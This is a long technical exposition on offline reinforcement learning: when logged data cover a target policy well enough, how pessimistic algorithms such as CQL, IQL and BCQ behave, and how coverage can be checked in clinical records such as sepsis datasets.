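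To tell the worlds apart, an analyst has to find conditions that appear in the records both as a result of B and as the starting point of a recorded outcome. If 60 yes-or-no items describe a condition, there are about 10¹⁸ possible conditions, and such matches almost never occur. The proof implies that, with 50,000 records, every method has some version of this problem in which it picks the wrong treatment at least a quarter of the time. The number of records at which this holds grows about tenfold with every ten items added. A hospital that could experiment would only need to give B to about a hundred patients and count the recoveries.

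Completeness rules this problem out, but it requires a very large class of functions. Updating the first candidate function by the rules of World 2 gives a value of 1/2 to the conditions that B can cause and 1/6 to the others. A complete class would need a separate function for every set of conditions that B might cause, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

Foster and colleagues call this problem *over-coverage*. A coverage coefficient requires the data to contain what policies visit, but it does not penalise data for also containing irrelevant records. Here, deleting those records would make the problem easy, but the analyst cannot tell which ones they are. In their second theorem, policies generate the data, so every recorded situation is reachable. The construction stacks many layers of intermediate conditions to make Z extremely rare instead of impossible.

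If the records followed each patient from treatment B to the final outcome, the hospital could count recoveries after B. Foster and colleagues left open whether complete trajectories would avoid the problem in general, and Jia and colleagues proved that they do not. In the worst case, the amount of data needed depends on coverage in a simplified process that merges all situations the candidate functions cannot distinguish. In the hospital example, all the intermediate conditions merge into one. Outcome Z then seems to follow treatment B 3/8 of the time, but the data never show what happens after Z, so the coefficient of the merged process is infinite.

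Jia and colleagues also show how to convert any hard problem whose data come from a policy into one that is equally hard with complete trajectories. Their theorem covers evaluating a given policy, not finding a good one. Trajectories still help when episodes are short. Importance sampling can use them without a value function, and the amount of data it needs grows with the number of steps but not with the number of situations.

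All these theorems describe worst cases. Their constructions require outcome frequencies to match exactly, and nothing suggests that hospital records have this structure. The theorems rule out a general guarantee from coverage and realizability alone, so any such guarantee needs a further assumption. One candidate is determinism, meaning that every action has only one possible consequence. Foster and colleagues note that in this case, realizability and coverage of every policy are enough.

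### Adding a model of the density ratio

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, replace completeness with a second realizability assumption. Their algorithm, PRO-RL, searches for the best occupancy d instead of searching for a policy directly. Every possible occupancy satisfies a balance equation,

d(s) = (1 − γ)μ₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

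where μ₀ is the distribution of starting situations, P is the probability of moving to s, and the sum runs over all previous situations and actions. The algorithm maximises the expected reward under d minus α times a penalty on the density ratio d/μ. With the simplest choice of penalty, this is the average density ratio up to a constant, so it restricts the same quantity as a chi-squared penalty.

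PRO-RL requires one class of functions that contains the density ratio of the best policy under this penalised objective, and another that contains the corresponding value function. The data need to cover only that policy. Other methods had required conditions to hold for every policy or every candidate function. In an extension, Zhan and colleagues show that the algorithm can compete with the best policy whose density ratio stays below a chosen limit, provided the data come from a single behaviour policy.

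The penalty is essential to the proof. Suppose the algorithm must first choose between going left, where it always gets a reward of 1, and going right, where one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The data never cover the situation on the right. The penalty makes the algorithm go left. Without it, the algorithm may go right, even with infinite data, because both directions are equally good for someone who knows which action gives the reward. It would then have to guess between the two actions.

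PRO-RL's guarantee requires far more data than pessimism with completeness. To come within ε of the best policy, pessimism needs a number of records proportional to 1/ε². PRO-RL needs 1/ε⁴ to come that close to the best policy under the penalised objective, and 1/ε⁶ to come that close to the truly best one. At the 1/ε⁶ rate, halving the permitted loss takes 64 times as many records. With a coverage coefficient of 5, γ = 0.95 and a permitted loss of 10% of the maximum return, the bounds are about 200,000 records for pessimism and 10¹⁸ for PRO-RL, before constants and logarithms. These amounts are sufficient, but the algorithm may need fewer. Jiang and Xie report that later work improved the rate, often by adding assumptions.

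This result is consistent with the impossibility theorems. In the hospital example, the density ratio of treatment B is positive for the conditions that B can cause and zero for the rest. A class that is certain to contain this ratio must allow for every possible set of conditions, so the logarithm of its size, which enters the bound, grows with the number of conditions. A small class would work only if the hospital already knew roughly which conditions B can cause. Modelling density ratios is therefore useful when someone has such knowledge, but it cannot extract that knowledge from the data.

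### When covering the target policy is not enough

The single-policy guarantee for pessimism applies to one decision maker who sees everything relevant and whose return includes the early steps. If any of these conditions fails, data that cover the target policy may not be enough to determine how good it is.

In a game, players want an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose two players each choose A or B, equal choices end in a draw, and the data contain only draws, half of them AA and half BB. The equilibrium is AA if A beats B and BB if B beats A. The data cover the equilibrium with a coefficient of 2 in either case, but it is impossible to tell from such data, however much there is, which choice wins. Jiang and Xie describe the condition that Cui and Du (2022) found sufficient for two-player games in which one side's gain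 is the other's loss. It requires the data to cover every pair of strategies in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything. This is as demanding as all-policy coverage for each player's departures from the equilibrium.

Coverage can also fall short when the aim is the highest average reward over an unlimited run. The natural occupancy is then the long-run distribution of situations, which gives no weight to the steps the policy took to get there. For example, suppose a robot starts at a junction where one corridor leads to a charging station that gives a reward of 1 per step forever and the other leads to a pit. The best policy spends all but the first moments at the station, so data collected only at the station cover its long-run distribution perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, but don't show which corridor to take. The discounted occupancy used so far avoids this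 problem by giving the first step a weight of 1 − γ, but that weight approaches zero as γ approaches 1. If the robot could leave the pit and try again, it could choose at random until it reached the station, and the early mistakes would not affect the long-run average.

Hidden information brings back the curse of horizon. When the current record omits relevant information about the past, a common solution is to treat the whole history of observations and actions as the situation. Jiang and Xie point out that the density ratio then becomes the ratio for the whole trajectory. In the earlier process with two actions and 20 steps, this raises the coefficient from 2 to 1,048,576. Research on weaker conditions for such problems is recent, and those proposed so far differ from ordinary coverage.

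Unrecorded causes of past decisions are a worse problem, because more data do not help. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, which doctors can see but the records do not show. Doctors give a strong drug to 90% of frail patients and 10% of the others. The drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 40% in frail patients and from 90% to 95% in the rest. In the records, only 45.5% of treated patients recover, against 84% of untreated ones, because most treated patients were frail. Yet the overall recovery rate would be 67.5% if everyone received the drug and 60% if nobody did. A pessimistic algorithm would still recommend against the drug, with more confidence as the records accumulate. The coverage coefficient is 2 for both policies, so it does not help detect the error.

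### One response or many steps

Most of these obstacles disappear when each episode consists of one prompt and one response from a language model. There is no next situation, so the one-step update is just the expected reward, and Bellman completeness reduces to realizability of the reward model. Errors also can't grow over later steps. Unrecorded causes are less of a concern if a model generated the stored responses, because those responses depended only on the prompt, which the dataset contains. If people wrote the responses, however, an expert may have known something about the person asking that the dataset omits.

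The remaining difficulty is the density ratio of complete responses, which does not shrink when a response is divided into words. Adding a given word to a text has a deterministic result, but once two texts differ, they never become the same. The possible texts therefore form a tree like the one in which no dataset can cover every policy.

An agent that uses software tools or talks with a person over many turns faces a sequential problem again. The same command can produce different results on different days, so determinism no longer helps. The person's intentions and the state of remote systems are partly hidden. If the agent treats its full transcript as the situation, the density ratios of its steps multiply, so a ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 steps can compound to about 9,100. A short summary would let different histories share evidence, but only if it kept everything that affects what happens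 next. If the agent negotiates or competes with others who adapt to it, stored transcripts of successful behaviour do not show how they would respond to a change. In a long task, the data also have to cover the early steps that lead to a good position, even if those steps are a tiny share of the whole.

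## What happens in control experiments when coverage is thin?

Researchers usually study sequential decisions in simulators, where they can train a policy on stored records and then run it to measure its true return. Most of these experiments use neural networks, for which nobody can search the version space exactly or compute a valid error margin for every situation and action. The methods in these experiments therefore only approximate pessimism, and each departs from part of the theory.

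### Four approximations of pessimism

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in their paper on the hopping robot, restricts the actions the policy can choose. A generator network learns to imitate the logged actions. In each situation it proposes n candidates, a second network shifts each by at most Φ, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is imitation. With Φ = 0 and n > 1, it is best-of-n sampling from the generator at every step. As n and Φ both grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

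Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simpler version, which allows only recorded actions, does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded situation. The proof requires a finite number of situations, data in complete trajectories, and deterministic outcomes, so that one record of an action is enough to know its result. With random outcomes, the simple version can fail. In the thousand-action example, every action has a record, so it would allow all of them and pick a poor one that happened to turn out well. The neural version would mostly avoid this mistake because its generator seldom proposes rare actions, but the proof does not cover that version.

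*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) leaves all actions available and lowers the values of those that the data do not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the value function to minimise

α × [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − (average of Q over the logged actions) ] + ½ × (Bellman error)²,

averaged over the data. The logarithm is close to the highest value in the situation, so the first term pushes down whichever action currently looks best. The second term pushes the logged actions back up.

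Their main theorem concerns a version that lowers the values of the current policy's own actions. With unlimited data, this version reduces the policy's estimated value at each step by α times

Σₐ π(a|s) × [π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − 1],

where π_D is the behaviour policy. This is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. If doctors gave a treatment in half of all cases, a policy that always gives it loses α per step. If they gave it in 5% of cases, the policy loses 19α per step, or 380α over an effective horizon of 20 steps. The deduction depends on the treatment's share of the records and not on their number, so it is the same for 100 records as for a million unless the user reduces α.

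If α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. The basic proof assumes that the value function can take any form and that every action occurs in every recorded situation. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear functions and to an idealised model of neural networks, but users of real networks do not know how large α has to be. The bound also applies only to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimated values of individual logged actions can still be too high.

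*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never uses the value of an unrecorded action. IQL replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with V(s), which it fits to the values of the recorded actions. The fit minimises a squared error weighted by τ for actions whose value is above V(s) and by 1 − τ for those whose value is below it. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best one.

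If one logged action in ten is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, V(s) is 0.21 with τ = 0.7, 0.50 with τ = 0.9 and 0.92 with τ = 0.99. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ as the degree of optimism within the data, and 0.7 as a balance between using the best actions and trusting noise. IQL then trains a policy to imitate the logged actions, giving more weight to those with higher values. It avoids errors about unseen actions, but it provides no lower bound, and the fit does not discount an action whose estimated value rests on one lucky record.

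*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) started from TD3, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, and added one term. The resulting method, TD3+BC, trains a policy to maximise

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the logged action and λ sets the balance between value and imitation. It matched the best methods of the time on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for simulated control tasks, and took less than half the computation.

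TD3+BC penalizes the squared distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones, so none of the harm bounds for density ratios apply. If half the recorded drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the action with the smallest average squared distance from theirs is to drive straight into the obstacle.

None of these neural methods keeps the single-policy guarantee. They train values by some form of repeated regression, and Jiang and Xie treat fitted regression as the theoretical version of many popular methods. Fitted regression requires Bellman completeness, which nobody can verify for a large network.

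### Varying the data

Fujimoto and colleagues designed one of their hopping-robot datasets for good coverage. They trained an agent for a million steps, adding strong random noise to its movements, and stored everything it experienced. A second agent, trained only on these records with the ordinary algorithm DDPG, still had highly unstable value estimates and did much worse than the first. BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every dataset. It also did well on 100,000 steps from an expert that moved at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other movements. Plain imitation did poorly on that data, though it did best on clean expert data.

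*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing offline methods could not beat the behaviour policy when all the data came from that one policy.

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied the data more systematically. It created 150 datasets from six small games and control tasks, using five ways of collecting data and repeating each combination five times. Training nine algorithms five times on each dataset produced 6,750 policies. The study measured each dataset's quality by its average return, and its coverage by the number of distinct pairs of situation and action.

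The table gives average scores over the six tasks, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the score of the best policy found by online training. DQN is ordinary Q-learning with a neural network and no protection against unseen actions.

| Source of the data | Imitation | DQN | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 80% random, 20% expert | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
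| Expert with 20% random actions | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Everything from an online training run | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Expert only | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

DQN does well except when the data come only from an expert. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, the expert datasets contain 5,000 to 9,000 distinct state-action pairs, compared with 55,000 to 91,000 in datasets recorded over a whole training run. DQN scored 0.01 when trained on the expert data, even though nearly all the play in those data is good. BCQ and CQL avoid this failure because they fall back on imitating the expert, but on average they do no better than imitation alone.

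DQN also sometimes did poorly with wide coverage. On the full training records for Breakout, it scored 0.39 while BCQ scored 0.98, so the records contained enough to learn from. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) found the same contrast between the methods: adding coverage to high-quality data improved DQN substantially but made little difference to CQL.

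Counting distinct state-action pairs is only a rough measure of coverage, because it doesn't show whether a good policy would need those pairs. On three simulated walking robots, algorithms approached the online agent's performance only when much of the data came from an expert. *A Dataset Perspective* suggests that useful movements are a tiny part of what such a robot can do, so random actions seldom produce them.

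Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, replaced random actions with deliberate exploration. Their agents controlled simulated robots for a million steps without a task, exploring, for example, by seeking situations that a predictive model got wrong. The researchers then added task rewards to the data and trained five algorithms on it. Plain TD3 consistently beat TD3+BC, CQL and CRR, a form of filtered imitation.

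For a two-legged walker, TD3's average return over four tasks was 106% higher with exploratory data than with data from an agent that had been learning to stand. On tasks that agent had not practised, a mixture with only 25% exploratory data was nearly as good as exploratory data alone. TD3+BC was still the strongest method when the data had been collected for the task being tested.

This agrees with the theory, since exploration comes closer to all-policy coverage than expert records do. It fits less well with the failure of DDPG on Fujimoto and colleagues' varied dataset. The difference could come from the data, since the earlier dataset came from an agent pursuing one task, whereas Yarats and colleagues' agents sought out variety. The algorithm may also matter, because TD3, unlike DDPG, trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, which is a mild form of pessimism. Neither study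 isolates these factors.

More exploration was not always better. For a robot arm, deliberate exploration gave worse data than purely random movement because it took the arm outside its useful workspace. On a running task, the learned policies remained far from optimal. A hospital could not explore in this way.

Later studies of other problems also suggest that coverage matters. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) studied very large populations of interacting agents and found that coverage predicted performance better than the quality of the recorded behaviour did, except when the data was purely random or purely expert. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that coverage mattered more than quality in scheduling jobs on machines, and could make even random schedules useful for training.

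The 2025 paper attributes this to two features of scheduling: the reward at each step tracks the final completion time exactly, and every schedule takes the same number of steps. It also notes that a dataset with both broad coverage and high quality may still have too few records near the situations a good policy visits. One of its datasets had the densest records near good schedules but only about half as many distinct pairs as the random dataset.

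### When is learning better than imitation?

If conservative methods fall back on imitation when coverage is thin, a developer with expert data might as well imitate. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare bounds on the loss for tasks whose total return is at most 1. Let S be the number of situations, H the effective horizon, N the number of records and C the coverage coefficient of the best policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bounds are

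imitation: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

conservative learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N.

With 100 situations, a horizon of 100, 10 million records and perfect expert data (C = 1), the bound is 0.001 for imitation and 0.033 for conservative learning. If C rises to 1.01, the bound for imitation rises to 0.50, while the bound for conservative learning hardly changes. Imitation copies the expert's small mistakes, and more data do not remove them. A change in starting conditions can also raise C above 1, even if the expert is flawless.

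When C is exactly 1, Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on SH/N in the worst case. Real tasks may be easier. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways and needs precision only when it closes its grip. A method that uses rewards can learn which approaches are good enough, whereas imitation learning trains the robot to reproduce the expert's exact choice everywhere.

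The experiments compared imitation with CQL on equal amounts of data. The noisy data came from scripted experts that sometimes failed. The table shows success rates, averaged over three runs for the expert data. "Tuned" means the researchers adjusted the network using only signals from offline training, such as extremely negative values, which they took as a sign of overfitting.

| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
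|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |
| Medium maze | 53% | 21% | 56% | not reported |
| Large maze | 5% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

On the three grasping tasks, data with mistakes were far more useful than perfect demonstrations because they showed what happens off the expert's path and how to return to it. Expert data don't include recoveries if the expert never needs one. On a door-opening task with human demonstrations, however, imitation did better than tuned CQL, succeeding 86% of the time compared with 79%.

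### Situations that appear only at deployment

CQL and IQL protect against unfamiliar actions in recorded situations. Kumar and colleagues noted in the original CQL paper that training never uses values for unrecorded situations, but the finished policy may still enter them. As with rare harms, even a small chance of this at each step adds up over a long run.

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared IQL policies for six simulated tasks with a well-trained expert policy. It measured the average squared distance between each learned policy's actions and the expert's in three sets of situations: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the situations the learned policy reached when it was run.

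They then continued training the policies on new experience. In many tasks, the error stayed flat on both sets of recorded situations and fell only at deployment. The deployment error was also the best predictor of the policy's return. Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already be close to their best in situations the data cover, and that failures often come from situations outside the data. Distance from an expert is an imperfect measure, since a different action can be just as good, but the pattern held in several kinds of task.

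An ordinary validation test would not have detected any of the improvement. It would also fail to detect a policy that behaves well in recorded situations but badly just outside them.

Collecting more varied data reduced the problem. When Park and colleagues added noise to an expert's actions during data collection, the learned policies generally improved, even though the recorded behaviour got worse. They recommend broad coverage, particularly around the situations a good policy is likely to reach.

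They also tested two remedies that need no new training data. One shifts each action at deployment in the direction that raises its estimated value, and the other keeps adjusting the policy to the situations it meets. Both improved returns on many tasks, but they rely on the learned value function where the least data supports it. A simulated robot can fall over without causing harm, so better average returns in these tests do not establish that the remedies are safe elsewhere.

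### Missing data, excessive conservatism or poor optimization?

Experiments can separate the possible causes of a low return by changing one thing at a time. If missing data are the cause, changing the algorithm should help little and adding the right records should help a lot. *A Dataset Perspective* includes a task in which a car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley, which random actions rarely achieve. On random data, DQN and BCQ both scored 0.42 and CQL scored 0.35. Replacing a fifth of the records with expert ones raised the scores to 0.85, 0.90 and 0.79. Changing the data therefore affected the scores much more than constraining the algorithm did.

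A method is too conservative when loosening its constraint improves results on the same data, as when plain TD3 beat TD3+BC on exploratory records. Park and colleagues found a less obvious form of this problem in the last step of IQL, the weighted imitation that turns values into a policy. Across 15,488 training runs, they varied how much data was used to learn the values and how much was used to learn the policy. They compared weighted imitation with a method like TD3+BC, which follows the value function directly while staying near the logged actions. The direct method was at least as good in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task, it scored 191, while weighted imitation scored 99 with the same value function.

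Weighted imitation can only average logged actions, so it cannot move beyond them even where the value function supports a small step. It also uses the data inefficiently, which is a failure of optimization as much as of caution. A record with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e², so a few records can dominate and the policy overfits to them.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's scores on two walking tasks fell as the share of random data mixed with expert data rose. The chi-squared penalty would produce this effect. A policy that always takes the expert's action is penalized by α if that action makes up half the records in a situation, and by 9α if it makes up a tenth. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of TD3 with TD3+BC, because a larger share of random data can also mean fewer expert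 records to learn from.

If a change in training raises the return while the data and method stay the same, optimization probably caused the earlier low return. On the medium maze, tuning raised CQL's success rate from 21% to 56% with the same data. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed details of IQL one at a time and found five that each lowered its total score by 14% to 17%. These included the learning rate, reward scaling, whether the policy and values train together, and a high τ, although τ also changes how optimistic the method is. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained leading results by adding several recent design choices to TD3+BC. Differences between published algorithms' results can therefore reflect such details as much as how the algorithms handle thin coverage.

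The right remedy depends on the cause. Loosening the penalty helps an overcautious method, but it makes inflated values more dangerous where data are missing. In a simulator, researchers can try each change and measure the result. *A Dataset Perspective* ran the policies in the environment and scored each algorithm by the best one that appeared during training. Someone with only a fixed dataset cannot select a policy this way, so they should expect lower scores than the paper reports.

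## Can coverage be checked from the dataset?

The coverage coefficient compares a new policy's occupancy with the data, but the records show only what happened to patients under their doctors' treatment. Suppose a policy would withhold vasopressors from very ill patients. A hospital can count how often its doctors did this, but to calculate the coefficient it also has to know what condition these patients would be in four hours later, what the policy would do next, and so on to the end of the stay. If doctors almost never withheld the drug, the records don't contain this information. Estimating where a policy leads requires good coverage, and a large coefficient means coverage is poor, so the coefficient is hardest to estimate when it is large.

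Jiang and Xie point out that held-out data can reliably test any classifier. With 10,000 held-out examples, the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, however the classifier works. Held-out hospital records can't test a new policy this reliably, because they too come from the doctors' existing practice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) lists reliable estimation of the coverage coefficient as an open problem, so researchers rely on indirect checks.

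### Effective sample size

A common check measures how many records an importance-sampling estimate really uses. For weights w₁, …, wₙ, the effective sample size is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n if all weights are equal and 1 if only one patient has a non-zero weight. Suppose that, of ten patients, one has a weight of 8, two have a weight of 1 and seven have a weight of 0. The weights add up to 10 and their squares to 66, so the ESS is 100/66, or about 1.5. Because these weights average 1, n/ESS = 6.6 is also an estimate of the average density ratio for whole trajectories.

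In the sepsis study, Gottesman and colleagues counted the patients with a non-zero weight, a more generous measure that would give 3 in this example. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 were informative about the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the policy. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action had only 167 informative patients.

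The remaining patients are also unrepresentative. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. The only complete stays that matched it were those of patients who had received neither, and these patients were less ill to begin with. One standard estimator ranked this policy above both the doctors' practice and the learned policy.

More recent studies have improved on these numbers only modestly. *Smart Imitator*, a 2025 study of sepsis, reports an ESS of 860 for its best policy, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians' policy. The method with the highest ESS, 1,266, had an estimated value well below the clinicians', so a high ESS does not mean that a policy is good.

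*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy designed to stay close to the doctors' own. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments, and a separate value model picks one. On 500 held-out patients, the effective sample size (ESS) was still only 1.9, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. Even a small network trained only to imitate the doctors had an ESS of only 2.46, because slight differences from the estimated behaviour policy multiply over about ten steps.

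At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues reduced the 25 treatments to five levels of vasopressor and mixed each policy with the clinicians' estimated behaviour until the ESS of the weights reached a set minimum. The ESS then stayed above 97 in test groups of about 190 patients. But when the candidates came from the imitation network, choosing the best of eight no longer raised the estimated value.

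A short horizon does not guarantee a large ESS either. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients with only two decisions each and six possible drug strategies. The ESS was about 94, or 0.2% of the sample. Doctors chose one strategy for 59% of prescriptions and another for less than 2%.

A high ESS can also be misleading. The policy discussed earlier gives a 1% probability to an action that has a 1-in-100-million chance in the data, and otherwise follows the data. A dataset of 10,000 records will almost certainly not contain that action. All the observed weights are then 0.99, so the ESS is 10,000, the highest possible value, even though the true average density ratio is 10,001.

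Capping large weights, a common way to stabilise estimates, can also hide the problem. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) tests whether weighting makes sepsis patients with different treatment histories look alike in their recorded condition, as correct weights should. On test data, weighting helped for only the first two of up to 18 steps, or the first four for fluids alone. With capped weights, it seemed to help throughout. But over long histories nearly every weight reaches the cap, so patients count almost equally and the test in effect compares unweighted groups. An ESS computed from such weights would be close to n.

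The weights depend on an estimate of the doctors' behaviour. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the variance of weighted estimates for sepsis is highly sensitive to a threshold applied to that estimate.

### Density models and ensembles

Another approach is to fit a model of how common each situation and action is in the data, and to distrust a policy that chooses uncommon ones. This describes the data but not the situations the policy would lead to. It is also least reliable for the uncommon cases it is meant to flag. If 10,000 records contain no example of an action, its true probability could be one in 4,000 or one in a billion, and a policy that always takes it could have a density ratio of 4,000 or a billion. A density model will give an estimate in this range, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about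 how probabilities vary between similar cases. Steier notes that the best achievable accuracy for density ratios with many variables is not fully known, and that practical coverage checks of this kind lack rigorous confidence intervals.

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same dataset from different random starting points, or on different random samples of it. Where their predictions disagree, the data presumably don't determine the answer, so the method lowers its estimate. This works for errors caused by having few records, but the models can also agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier dose example, where patients received 2 or 4 units of a drug, every linear model in an ensemble trained on thousands of patients will predict nearly the same benefit at 6 units, even if 6 units are toxic.

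Pei and colleagues filter candidate treatments by the gap between two value estimates. They state that this gap is neither a calibrated measure of uncertainty nor a probability of clinical safety. If no candidate passes the filter, their system still picks one.

### Lower bounds on a policy's value

A hospital would not need the coefficient if it had a reliable lower bound on the policy's return, because poor coverage would make the bound low. The importance-sampling bound from the section on coverage is seldom tight enough. With 19,275 patients, 13 steps and an error probability of 5%, a policy that can make a treatment up to twice as likely at each step as the doctors did has a margin of 1.13 times the largest possible return, ignoring a constant, so the bound excludes nothing. If the policy can make a treatment at most 1.2 times as likely, the margin falls to 4% of the largest possible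 return.

Bounds based on value functions, such as those of the version-space method, can be much tighter, but they depend on realizability and completeness, which the hospital cannot verify from its records. If the chosen functions don't satisfy these assumptions, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value, as in the dose example.

The sepsis results of Pei and colleagues show how far two estimates of one policy can differ. They evaluated the imitation network with *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which trains a separate value function for a finished policy, and with a *doubly robust* estimator, which corrects that value function using importance weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, FQE gave 0.58 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.60) and the doubly robust estimator gave −0.48 (interval −0.82 to 0.90). The FQE interval is narrow because it reflects only variation between patients, not error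 in the fitted value function. For another policy, the doubly robust estimate was 1.14, higher than any possible return.

Statistical significance doesn't solve this. In Rhee's stroke study, FQE estimated that the learned policy was better than the doctors, with p = 0.0002 under one version of the reward. When Rhee removed the part of the reward that a model could predict from the patients' initial condition, the estimated gain fell by three quarters and was no longer significant. Where coverage is poor, Steier recommends reporting an interval for a policy's value and holding off on deployment.

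### Why recording more variables makes coverage worse

Recording more about each patient makes it less likely that doctors acted on information missing from the dataset. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) argue that recording more also makes good coverage less plausible, because the doctors' choices become easier to predict.

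They consider one decision, whether or not to treat. Let e(x) be the probability that a patient with recorded variables x receives the treatment. *Strict overlap* is the assumption that

η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η

for every patient, where η is a positive constant. If η is 0.1, a policy of treating everyone has a density ratio of at most 10. If doctors treat half of all patients, it also follows that no combination of variables is more than (1 − η)/η = 9 times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones.

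Suppose each of several independent signs is present in 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. A single sign predicts treatment only weakly. But a combination of six signs is 1.5⁶ = 11.4 times as common among treated patients, which already exceeds the limit of 9. With 47 signs, as many as there are variables in the sepsis records, the full combination is about 190 million times as common among treated patients.

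Real variables are not independent, so D'Amour and colleagues prove a more general result. With half the patients treated, strict overlap limits the KL divergence between the treated and untreated groups to

(1 − 2η) log((1 − η)/η),

which is 1.76 nats for η = 0.1, however many variables there are. The divergence is a sum with one term per variable, measuring what that variable adds to the ones before it. The average term must therefore shrink as the number of variables grows. With 47 variables it is at most 0.037 nats, about the difference between a sign present in 57% of treated patients and one present in 43% of untreated ones. With 1,000 variables, the percentages would be about 51.5 and 48.5. Doctors who choose treatments according to the patient's condition will usually produce larger differences.

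Under strict overlap, no classifier can predict treatment with an accuracy above 1 − η, so if a model predicts the doctors' choices for new patients with 97% accuracy, η is at most about 3%. Low accuracy doesn't show that overlap holds, because the classifier may be weak or the patients who are always treated may form a small group. In *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, Lei, D'Amour and colleagues develop a way to assess overlap without assumptions about how the variables are distributed.

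Some kinds of structure can rescue overlap:

- **Simple treatment decisions.** If doctors' choices depend on only a few variables, or on a hidden category of patient, overlap in those is enough. This also restricts which variables can distort the comparison, which may be implausible in intensive care.
- **Simple outcomes.** If the variables affect the outcome only through a summary such as a risk score, the hospital can compare patients with the same score, even if their exact combinations of variables never appear in both groups.
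- **A constant effect.** If a treatment helps everyone equally, an estimate from patients whose treatment varied applies to the rest.

The hospital can also drop the patients whose treatment was too predictable, which is called *trimming*. If the best possible classifier mispredicts the treatment of 2% of patients and the hospital wants η = 0.1, it can keep at most 0.02/0.1 = 20% of patients. Its conclusions then apply only to that group, unless the treatment effect is the same for everyone.

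A hospital can also group similar situations so that each group has more records, but the result may depend on how it groups them. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

### Choosing the penalty without new trials

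The right strength for the pessimism penalty is hard to find from the data. Suppose treatment A succeeded in 60% of 10,000 cases and treatment B in 12 of 16, or 75%. With a penalty of α/√N, A scores 0.60 − 0.01α and B scores 0.75 − 0.25α. The method picks B if α is below 0.625 and A if it is above. The better setting depends on B's true success rate, which is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction with only 16 records. Setting aside half the records to test different values of α would leave only eight cases of B in the test set.

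For a single decision, the margin from the section on pessimism gives a cautious α of about 1.5 here. There is no such formula for neural networks, so researchers train many policies with different settings and keep the one with the highest estimated value. But a weaker penalty lets a policy move further from the data, where estimates have larger errors, so choosing the highest estimate again favours policies whose value is overestimated.

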